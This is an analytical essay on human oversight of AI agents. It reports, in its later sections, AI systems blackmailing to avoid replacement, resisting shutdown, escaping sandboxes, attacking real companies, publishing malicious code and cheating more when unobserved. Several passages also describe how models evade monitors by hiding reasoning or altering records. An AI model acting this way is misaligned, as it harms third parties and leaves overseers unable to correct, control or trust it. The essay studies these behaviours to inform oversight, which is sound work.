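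Adding reviewers helps least with the faults that are hardest to see. In the programming study, participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest. If two people checked independently at those rates, at least one would find an easy defect about 94 per cent of the time, but a hard one about 15 per cent.

### When the system knows more than its supervisor

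Many of these remedies work by helping a supervisor use knowledge that the system lacks, but in some fields the supervisor may know less than the system.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026).

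Suppose one of these physicians supervised the system on 100 of the very hard cases and substituted their own diagnosis whenever the two disagreed. If the physician's errors were independent of the system's, the physician would correct about 6 of the system's 17 mistakes and spoil about 53 of its 83 correct diagnoses. In reality, the two probably often misdiagnose the same cases, which would lower both numbers. But the physician would still spoil 47 more diagnoses than they corrected, because their score is 47 points lower than the system's.

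The *Science* study did not test this arrangement, and a sensible physician would not overrule the system every time. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may be able to confirm it with a blood test once the system suggests it. A recruiter who could not rank 400 applicants consistently can still see that the program has credited an applicant with a diploma that isn't on the CV.

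People may also adopt the AI's answer. In another study from *Science*, an experiment on decisions about patients' care, physicians using GPT-4 scored 41 per cent, GPT-4 alone 42 per cent, and physicians without AI 34 per cent. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, suggested in comments published by the Science Media Centre that the doctors might be deferring to the AI unconsciously. The scores fit that explanation, but the doctors and the model could have reached similar averages with different answers. The study also used real records from 76 emergency patients. On these, another model, o1, was right in 67 per cent of cases and two senior physicians in 55 and 50 per cent, a much smaller gap than on Microsoft's very hard cases.

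People still have better judgment than AI models in some kinds of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some standards exist only in the user's mind, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result often changed while the agent was working. They concluded that human review would probably remain critical even as models improved.

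This evidence favours dividing the work between the person and the system over having the person repeat the system's judgement. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments differed in other ways that could explain this. For example, a program might check qualifications while a recruiter judges whether an applicant would suit a particular store.

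### The cost of reviewing long tasks

Supervisors also need enough time. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

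The figure describes how long a person would take, not how long the model runs. If reviewing work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a 27-hour task takes 2.7 hours to review. An agent that finished ten such tasks a day would need more than three full-time reviewers. The reviewers could not assume most of the work was sound, because a model fails about half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon.

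Repeating the work would be a more thorough check, but it is expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, or over $10,000 per attempt. Automatic tests are far cheaper where an answer is checkable, but they find only the problems somebody thought to test for, and the silent defects in the programming study had all passed such tests.

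The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true figure between about 12 and 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for models. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

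In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents did worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures.

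These criticisms matter for forecasts of what AI will soon do, but they should do little to reassure supervisors. If agents fail more often at long, messy tasks than the benchmarks suggest, reviewers have more errors to find, and they are less likely to have an automatic test to help them on those tasks.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how people supervise an agent outside experiments. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

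Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. This figure alone doesn't show that users review carelessly, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 1 per cent were harmful, the 3 per cent that users refused could include all of them. To tell whether review was careless, Anthropic would also need to know how many of the approved actions users should have refused.

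Anthropic's February 2026 report on agent autonomy, summarised on the site jc-aiwiki, found that new users let the agent proceed without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it at least 750 times, the share was over 40 per cent. The report, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes the change to growing trust and partly to users adjusting the default setting to suit themselves. Some of the difference may also arise because the most experienced users are those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

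Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble instead. This could be a good use of limited attention when the trouble is visible, but it would not help with errors that give no sign, such as the silent defects.

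In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking about each step, the default on most of its plans. The company reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people use it for longer, so outside tests would be useful. Still, the finding is plausible given how poorly people catch errors in the experiments. Once Article 26 applies, a deployer of a high-risk system could not use this finding to justify removing human supervisors.

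### The faults that researchers plant

Nearly all this research concerns independent faults. In the programming study, the researchers chose the silent defects in advance, so the code would have contained the same errors whether or not anyone read it. The defects resembled strategic faults in that they passed the visible checks and failed elsewhere, but the agent had no part in deciding when to make them.

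Even experiments that include manipulation usually place it outside the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, while it dealt with interfaces designed to trick users. The agent was a potential victim of an adversarial interface.

The low detection rates therefore count against the tool picture's claim about people, but they don't support the adversarial-agent picture. They suggest that a strategic system, if one existed, could easily get faults past reviewers. It could favour the kind of error that 8 per cent of reviewers find over the kind that 75 per cent find, so detection rates for planted errors probably overstate the share of strategic faults people would catch.

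It is also unclear how far the rates apply to ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying mostly on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A recruiter who could lose their job over a bad decision might check more carefully than a volunteer. But two-thirds of the tasks in the programming study contained an error, while a recruiter might read hundreds of correct rankings before seeing a wrong one, and it is probably harder to stay alert when errors are rare.

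## Experiments on whether models act against their controllers

To find out whether models would hide faults on purpose, researchers give a model a task that includes an opportunity to deceive its controllers or break their rules, and count how often it does so. The rate depends heavily on how they write the scenario, so it is usually more informative to compare two versions that differ in one respect, such as how clear the instructions are or whether the model thinks it is being tested.

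### Blackmail in a fictional company

In May 2025, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Opus 4 that included a test for blackmail. A month later, the company's study *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

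When the researchers removed the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the blackmail almost disappeared. This result matters more than the 96 per cent figure because it suggests that the models were responding to the conflict rather than making threats at random. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

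The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. The model had few legitimate ways to object, and it received the damaging information together with a reason to use it. This combination is unlikely in ordinary use. A hiring agent, for example, will seldom learn of a recruiter's affair just as the recruiter decides to switch the agent off. The researchers also reported that they knew of no such case in real use.

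In another version of the experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The difference suggests that the misbehaviour was strategic, but the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusions, and whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail seem more useful.

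Later Claude models rarely resorted to blackmail in these tests, but they also recognised tests more often. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Misaligned behaviour then increased in some scenarios, so at least part of the model's good behaviour had depended on suspecting a test.

### Shutdown and clearer instructions

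Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, tested in 2025 whether models would let people switch them off. A model solved simple maths problems on a computer and, partway through, received a warning that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instructions about shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow it.

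Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions in Palisade's test conflicted, since the model was told to finish a set of problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the test and found that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task, not to survive. When they stated that complying with shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

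Palisade replied with a larger study covering 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. It confirmed that clearer and stronger instructions changed the results a great deal but did not work for every model. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the rate of interference reached 97 per cent in some cases. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

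The Google DeepMind result persuasively explains why those three models resisted. It suggests that they misjudged which instruction mattered more, which is closer to the picture of AI as a tool than to that of a machine trying to preserve itself. The result is less reassuring about the stop button that Article 14 requires. If a hiring agent keeps sending rejection letters after the recruiter has pressed the button, because its instructions said to finish the batch, the applicants are affected in the same way whether or not the agent has a survival instinct. A provider could fix the wording once it knew about the conflict, but putting the switch where the agent cannot reach it would be safer.

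### The comparison with talking apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, some psychologists believed they had taught chimpanzees to use sign language. Later analysis suggested the animals were often copying or responding to their trainers' cues. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare that episode with research on deceptive AI. They argue that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They recommend proper control conditions, hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and more caution with words such as "scheming".

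Much of the work they reviewed deserved this criticism. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal above all else and it then breaks a rule, they may have measured only how well it follows the instruction. A model could also recognise that its situation resembles a story about a rogue AI and continue the story. Google found some evidence of this in its own models. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, removing phrases such as "powerful agentic AI" from the prompt reduced sabotage.

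This criticism matters less for the laws, because Summerfield and colleagues mainly questioned whether the evidence shows that models intend to deceive, and the Code's definition of deception does not require such intent. An agent that sends a threatening email because it is playing a role has still sent the email. The role-play explanation still matters for prediction, because an agent that misbehaves only when its prompt resembles a thriller should rarely do so in routine work, such as in a supermarket's personnel department.

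One response has been to make the tests less contrived. The same research on Gemini describes coding tasks in real codebases that Google's safety researchers use. Each task gave the model an opportunity to do something its job gave it no reason to do, such as tamper with a monitor, but the researchers did not plant any vulnerabilities. This removes the artificial scenario and most of the conflict between instructions. The setting is close to how Google uses its own models but quite far from how most deployers use theirs.

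### When the targets were real

The role-play objection looks weaker after an accident at AISI in July 2026. The institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by having it retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The headline of XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) indicates that in one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer.

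The instructions may have contributed. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) points out that the prompt urged the model not to give up if its first approach failed, and that the institute had accidentally given some of the harder tasks the wrong instructions, which made them seem impossible to solve as set. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes OpenAI's objection that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". Both points are fair, and they make the 21 per cent a poor estimate of how often the model would do such things at work.

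AISI then reran the situation in simulation and examined the model's reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

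The second finding matters more because the model could correctly answer a question about harm and still act as if the answer were different. If it had attacked only when it sincerely believed everyone was simulated, better information might have been enough to stop it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

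Evaluators can themselves be at fault in such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Their behaviour was more excusable than that of Mythos 5 because they had been given false information. Anthropic found the four cases among about 481 million transcripts, but these figures don't show how often models behave this way when they can, since in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to do anything similar.

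Ordinary testing did not predict the incidents with Mythos 5. In June 2026, Anthropic described the model's behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version raised the company's rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

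### An impossible task for Gemini

IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a similar experiment by the safety research company Trajectory Labs on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with its standard safeguards switched on. The researchers told a group of agents never to stop or give up, and asked them for the official answers to benchmark questions that did not exist.

About 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages, posing as Epoch AI staff in some of them. After Epoch AI learned about the experiment, the two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. Some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real site, and when the researchers blocked a route, agents found others.

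The instructions strongly encouraged this behaviour, and an agent forbidden to give up on an impossible task has no good way to stop. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Gemini has aims of its own, but better evidence about how an agent can pursue an aim it was given. The agents looked for another route whenever one closed, which is how people identify purposeful behaviour in the functional sense, and they left the people they wrote to with false beliefs. An agent that gets round its operators' restrictions because it pursues its task too persistently still fits the picture of AI as a potential adversary.

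An employer is unlikely to order an agent never to give up, but it might well ask for ten store managers with a qualification that no applicant has. It would then want the agent to report that no applicant qualifies.

### Lower rates in the newest models

By November 2026, the figures for Anthropic's models had improved sharply. Anthropic tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports these shares of scenarios:

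| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, so greater ability does not always make a model more likely to break restrictions. Earlier AISI tests also found an uneven pattern. When given the chance to continue an act of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview did so at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. These results count against the strongest version of the argument from instrumental goals, which holds that almost any sufficiently capable agent will resist its controllers. The details of a model's training seem to matter a great deal.

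A rate of 3.1 per cent is still high for some purposes. At that rate, an agent that had one such opportunity a day would take it about 11 times a year. However, every scenario gave the model an opportunity, and a hiring agent in a well-built system should have very few.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often detected that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, the fall from 39 per cent could partly reflect better detection of tests.

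### How models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, or its readiness to suspect, that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured the ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to sort 1,000 conversations and agent transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

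Those models are now old, and developers report that newer ones recognise tests more readily. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research observed so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

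In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of test cases, the highest published rate. This figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it believed it or how well it could recognise a test. Test results become a less reliable guide to ordinary behaviour if the model suspects a test more often during tests than during ordinary work, but AISI's figure covers only tests. If the model also considered the possibility in 95 per cent of its ordinary work, its suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from use, and its behaviour in tests could still be typical.

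Anthropic used a stricter measure, examining internal activity for signs that the model had treated a situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, its researchers found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic allows its models to suspect a test but asks them to behave the same either way. cheema complains that the company has said little about whether they do, since it has not reported how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

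The complaint is justified, because nobody can correct the 3.1 per cent without that number. Opus 5.5 gives one modest reason to doubt that awareness explains the whole improvement. It did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox and showed less evaluation awareness in the audits, though the two results come from different tests.

### What happens when researchers announce the test

The most direct experiment, and one of the smallest, is reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher writing as peralice. Models were given a programming task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable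 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model, Fable 5.1, cheated at nearly the same rate whether or not the test was announced, so a test would have measured its cheating roughly accurately. The newer model, Fable 5.2, cheated less than the older one in both conditions, but it cheated almost five times as often without the announcement as with it. An evaluator who always announced the test would have missed that difference. In the terms of the hiring example, Fable 5.1's faults in this task were mostly independent, while some of Fable 5.2's were strategic.

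The experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, used one environment and one added line. That line was peralice's pick for the most "telling" of the changes tried in an earlier post. It may also have worked as an instruction, since saying that an exercise measures behaviour implies that behaviour matters. A model might have responded just as well to a polite request not to cheat. Adding a condition with such a request and no mention of testing would help to separate the two explanations.

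In the same work, across a wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. peralice read some of the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, and at first believed the model's account of its solutions and suspected a fault in the grader. On closer inspection, the numbers in that account differed slightly from those in the code, which hid what the code was doing. This matters for human oversight because a recruiter reading a hiring agent's reasons for a ranking would be much less likely to notice such a discrepancy.

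### Why awareness cuts both ways

A model can behave worse when it suspects a test. In some cases found by the research on Gemini, the model concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass. The effect of suspicion depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is in.

| What the model concludes | Likely effect on its behaviour | Likely error in the result |
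|---|---|---|
| This is a test of whether it behaves well | It behaves better than it would in use | The test understates the risk |
| This is a test of whether it can deceive or break in | It behaves worse than it would in use | The test overstates the risk |
| This is a simulation in which nobody gets hurt | It behaves worse than it would if it took the situation to be real | The test overstates the risk, unless the model makes the same mistake in use |

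Evaluation awareness therefore weakens reassuring results, such as the 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, and can also make alarming ones unrepresentative. Sceptics and people worried about AI alike have to apply this caveat to both the blackmail study and the improvement since then. The exception in the last row comes from AISI's accident, where a model did make that mistake about real people.

Evaluation awareness also complicates the Code's requirements. Apollo Research (2026) connects it to the duties on rigorous evaluation, deception and safety margins. A provider can test rigorously by ordinary standards and still not know which row of the table its result belongs in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

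*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that developers used Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the software that evaluated those same models. An auditor would normally avoid this conflict of interest, because a misaligned model could interfere with its own evaluation. There is no sign that either model did so.

### Whether a monitor would notice

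If tests cannot settle how a model will behave in use, a developer can monitor it as it runs, usually by having a second AI model read the first one's actions, written reasoning, or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

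Written reasoning helps a monitor only if the model needs to write it. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use.

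AISI also asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. An unnamed model that AISI calls DERWENT escaped undetected in 32 per cent of its attempts. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

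These results are consistent with the low rate in Anthropic's own sandbox test. Anthropic measured propensity, or how often the model left the sandbox unprompted, while AISI measured ability by asking it to try. Mythos 5.2 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to break out unprompted, but it is probably better at doing so unnoticed. Since the Code's risk tiers depend on capabilities, a signatory cannot treat a more obedient model as safer in every respect if it has become better at evading monitors.

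Google once based its safety argument mainly on the limits of its models' abilities. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tested whether Gemini models could work out their own circumstances and get round oversight, and argued that a model that failed these tests very likely could not scheme successfully, whatever its inclinations. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on the model's good behaviour, but it holds only as long as models fail the tests. Google DeepMind now acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. In AISI's tests, Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

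OpenAI has reported a similar change in its agents, which write noticeably less reasoning when they learn they are being monitored. The company also says the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to monitor than before. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's agents also tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

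AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. A monitor has a good chance of catching an agent that needs several difficult steps to reach a company's payroll system, but a poorer chance of catching one that slants the wording of a candidate's summary, which takes a single step and looks like ordinary work.

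## What systems in use and outside reviews show

The experiments on people and models took place in situations that researchers designed. Agents at work also produce faults that nobody planned. An incident may be an independent fault, manipulation by an outsider, the pursuit of an assigned goal by unauthorised means, or an action against the people in charge. Only the last of these directly supports the adversarial-agent picture.

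### The vending-machine trials

Anthropic's vending-machine trials produced an unusually detailed record of an agent doing ordinary commercial work. In the first trial, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

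The agent lost money mainly through poor judgement. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees also talked it into giving discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

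On 31 March, the agent said it had discussed restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that software could do neither, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then told staff about a meeting that never took place, in which security had supposedly explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

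Gardhouse and colleagues count this as misleading company personnel, and the agent did give staff false information. But its internal notes recorded the same invented meeting, which suggests confusion rather than a cover story. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, and the most natural label is independent fault. Employees could see at once that the promise to wear a blazer was absurd, but a supervisor would have had more trouble catching the false payment account, because the instruction to use it looked like any other.

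Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a rule that the shopkeeper agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business improved. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. The same problem could affect an employer who has one AI agent supervise another.

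Staff could still manipulate the shopkeeper. One persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and it ended up announcing that an employee had won the actual job. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later got a free games console from the same system. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of these problems. A job applicant could try similar tricks on a hiring agent that interviews by chat.

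The agents did back down when somebody corrected them. They cancelled a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price after an employee explained that a 1958 law forbids such deals. The shopkeeper also dropped a plan to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. In these cases supervision worked as the tool picture assumes, because a person who knew the relevant rule noticed the fault and corrected it. But the discount codes came back, which shows that a correction may not last even if the agent never resists it.

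### Attacks on real systems

More serious incidents came to light in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts how this disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found intrusions by Claude models whose test environment had been open to the internet by mistake. All of these incidents happened in evaluations rather than in customers' use, but they affected real organisations.

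In one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional target of a hacking exercise shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic then reran the model from points partway through the transcript, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model went ahead much less often, which suggests it had been reckless in assuming it had permission, rather than indifferent to whether it did.

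Claude Mythos 5 went further and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. It needed a phone number to register an email address for the account, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database.

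In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the environment a simulation. Yet in the reruns, making the environment look more real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when there was unambiguous evidence that the environment was real. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs one at a time were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The prompt's false statement that there was no internet access therefore excuses Mythos 5 less than it first seems to.

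Anthropic changed its account of the incidents after this analysis. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models thought their targets were simulated. It later acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. An employer investigating a hiring agent would usually have only the agent's statements to rely on, because it cannot rerun the underlying model or examine its internal activity.

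An incident report describes a single run, and the same system in the same position might usually act differently. An internal research model stopped attacking as soon as it concluded that its targets were real, which made it look like the most responsible of the models in the record. When researchers reran it from the same point, it continued attacking in most runs, so its restraint may have been luck.

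OpenAI's case comes closer to an action against a controller. Its models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment, whereas Anthropic's models already had internet access. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also been communicating and collaborating before the attack. In each of Anthropic's runs a single model worked alone, and the company found no attempt to conceal evidence or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. Escaping a sandbox defeats a developer's control, but an agent might do this only to finish its task.

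OpenAI's internal agents tried to alter their own records and weaken monitoring. This is a clearer example of systems acting against their controller, even though the agents did not hide these attempts in their written reasoning.

| Case | What the agent did | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Vending trial, 2025 | Gave out a false payment account and invented a meeting | Independent fault |
| *Wall Street Journal* trial, 2025 | Gave away a games console at reporters' urging | Manipulation by outsiders |
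| Production database, 2025 | Wiped data although its instructions forbade changes | Independent fault or unauthorised means |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company and deleted records | Assigned goal, unauthorised means |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and broke into a database | Assigned goal, unauthorised means |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Escaped a sealed environment and attacked another company | Assigned goal, unauthorised means that defeated a control |
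| OpenAI's internal agents | Tried to alter records and weaken monitoring | Action against a controller |

### What developers find in their own logs

Anthropic's searches suggest that such incidents are rare but easy for a company to miss. The first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found six affected runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, or about one in 23,500. But it overlooked a set of transcripts that included a seventh affected run. That run took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. A wider scan then flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found nothing else as serious. Claude did the closer review, so the result is less independent than a check by outsiders.

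Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1 per cent of those 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare faults, even when the system hides nothing, though it works well for estimating how often common ones occur.

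Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes mistakes by human reviewers. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments, the tasks in which models learn by reward, for problems such as being open to cheating. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. This is the opposite of automation bias and resembles the experiments in which people made results worse by overruling a system that was right.

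A different safeguard lapsed for longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons were off for eleven months of contractors' conversations. The company failed here, not a model, but the lapse matters for any argument that relies on a clean record, because the value of that record as evidence depends on which controls were actually running.

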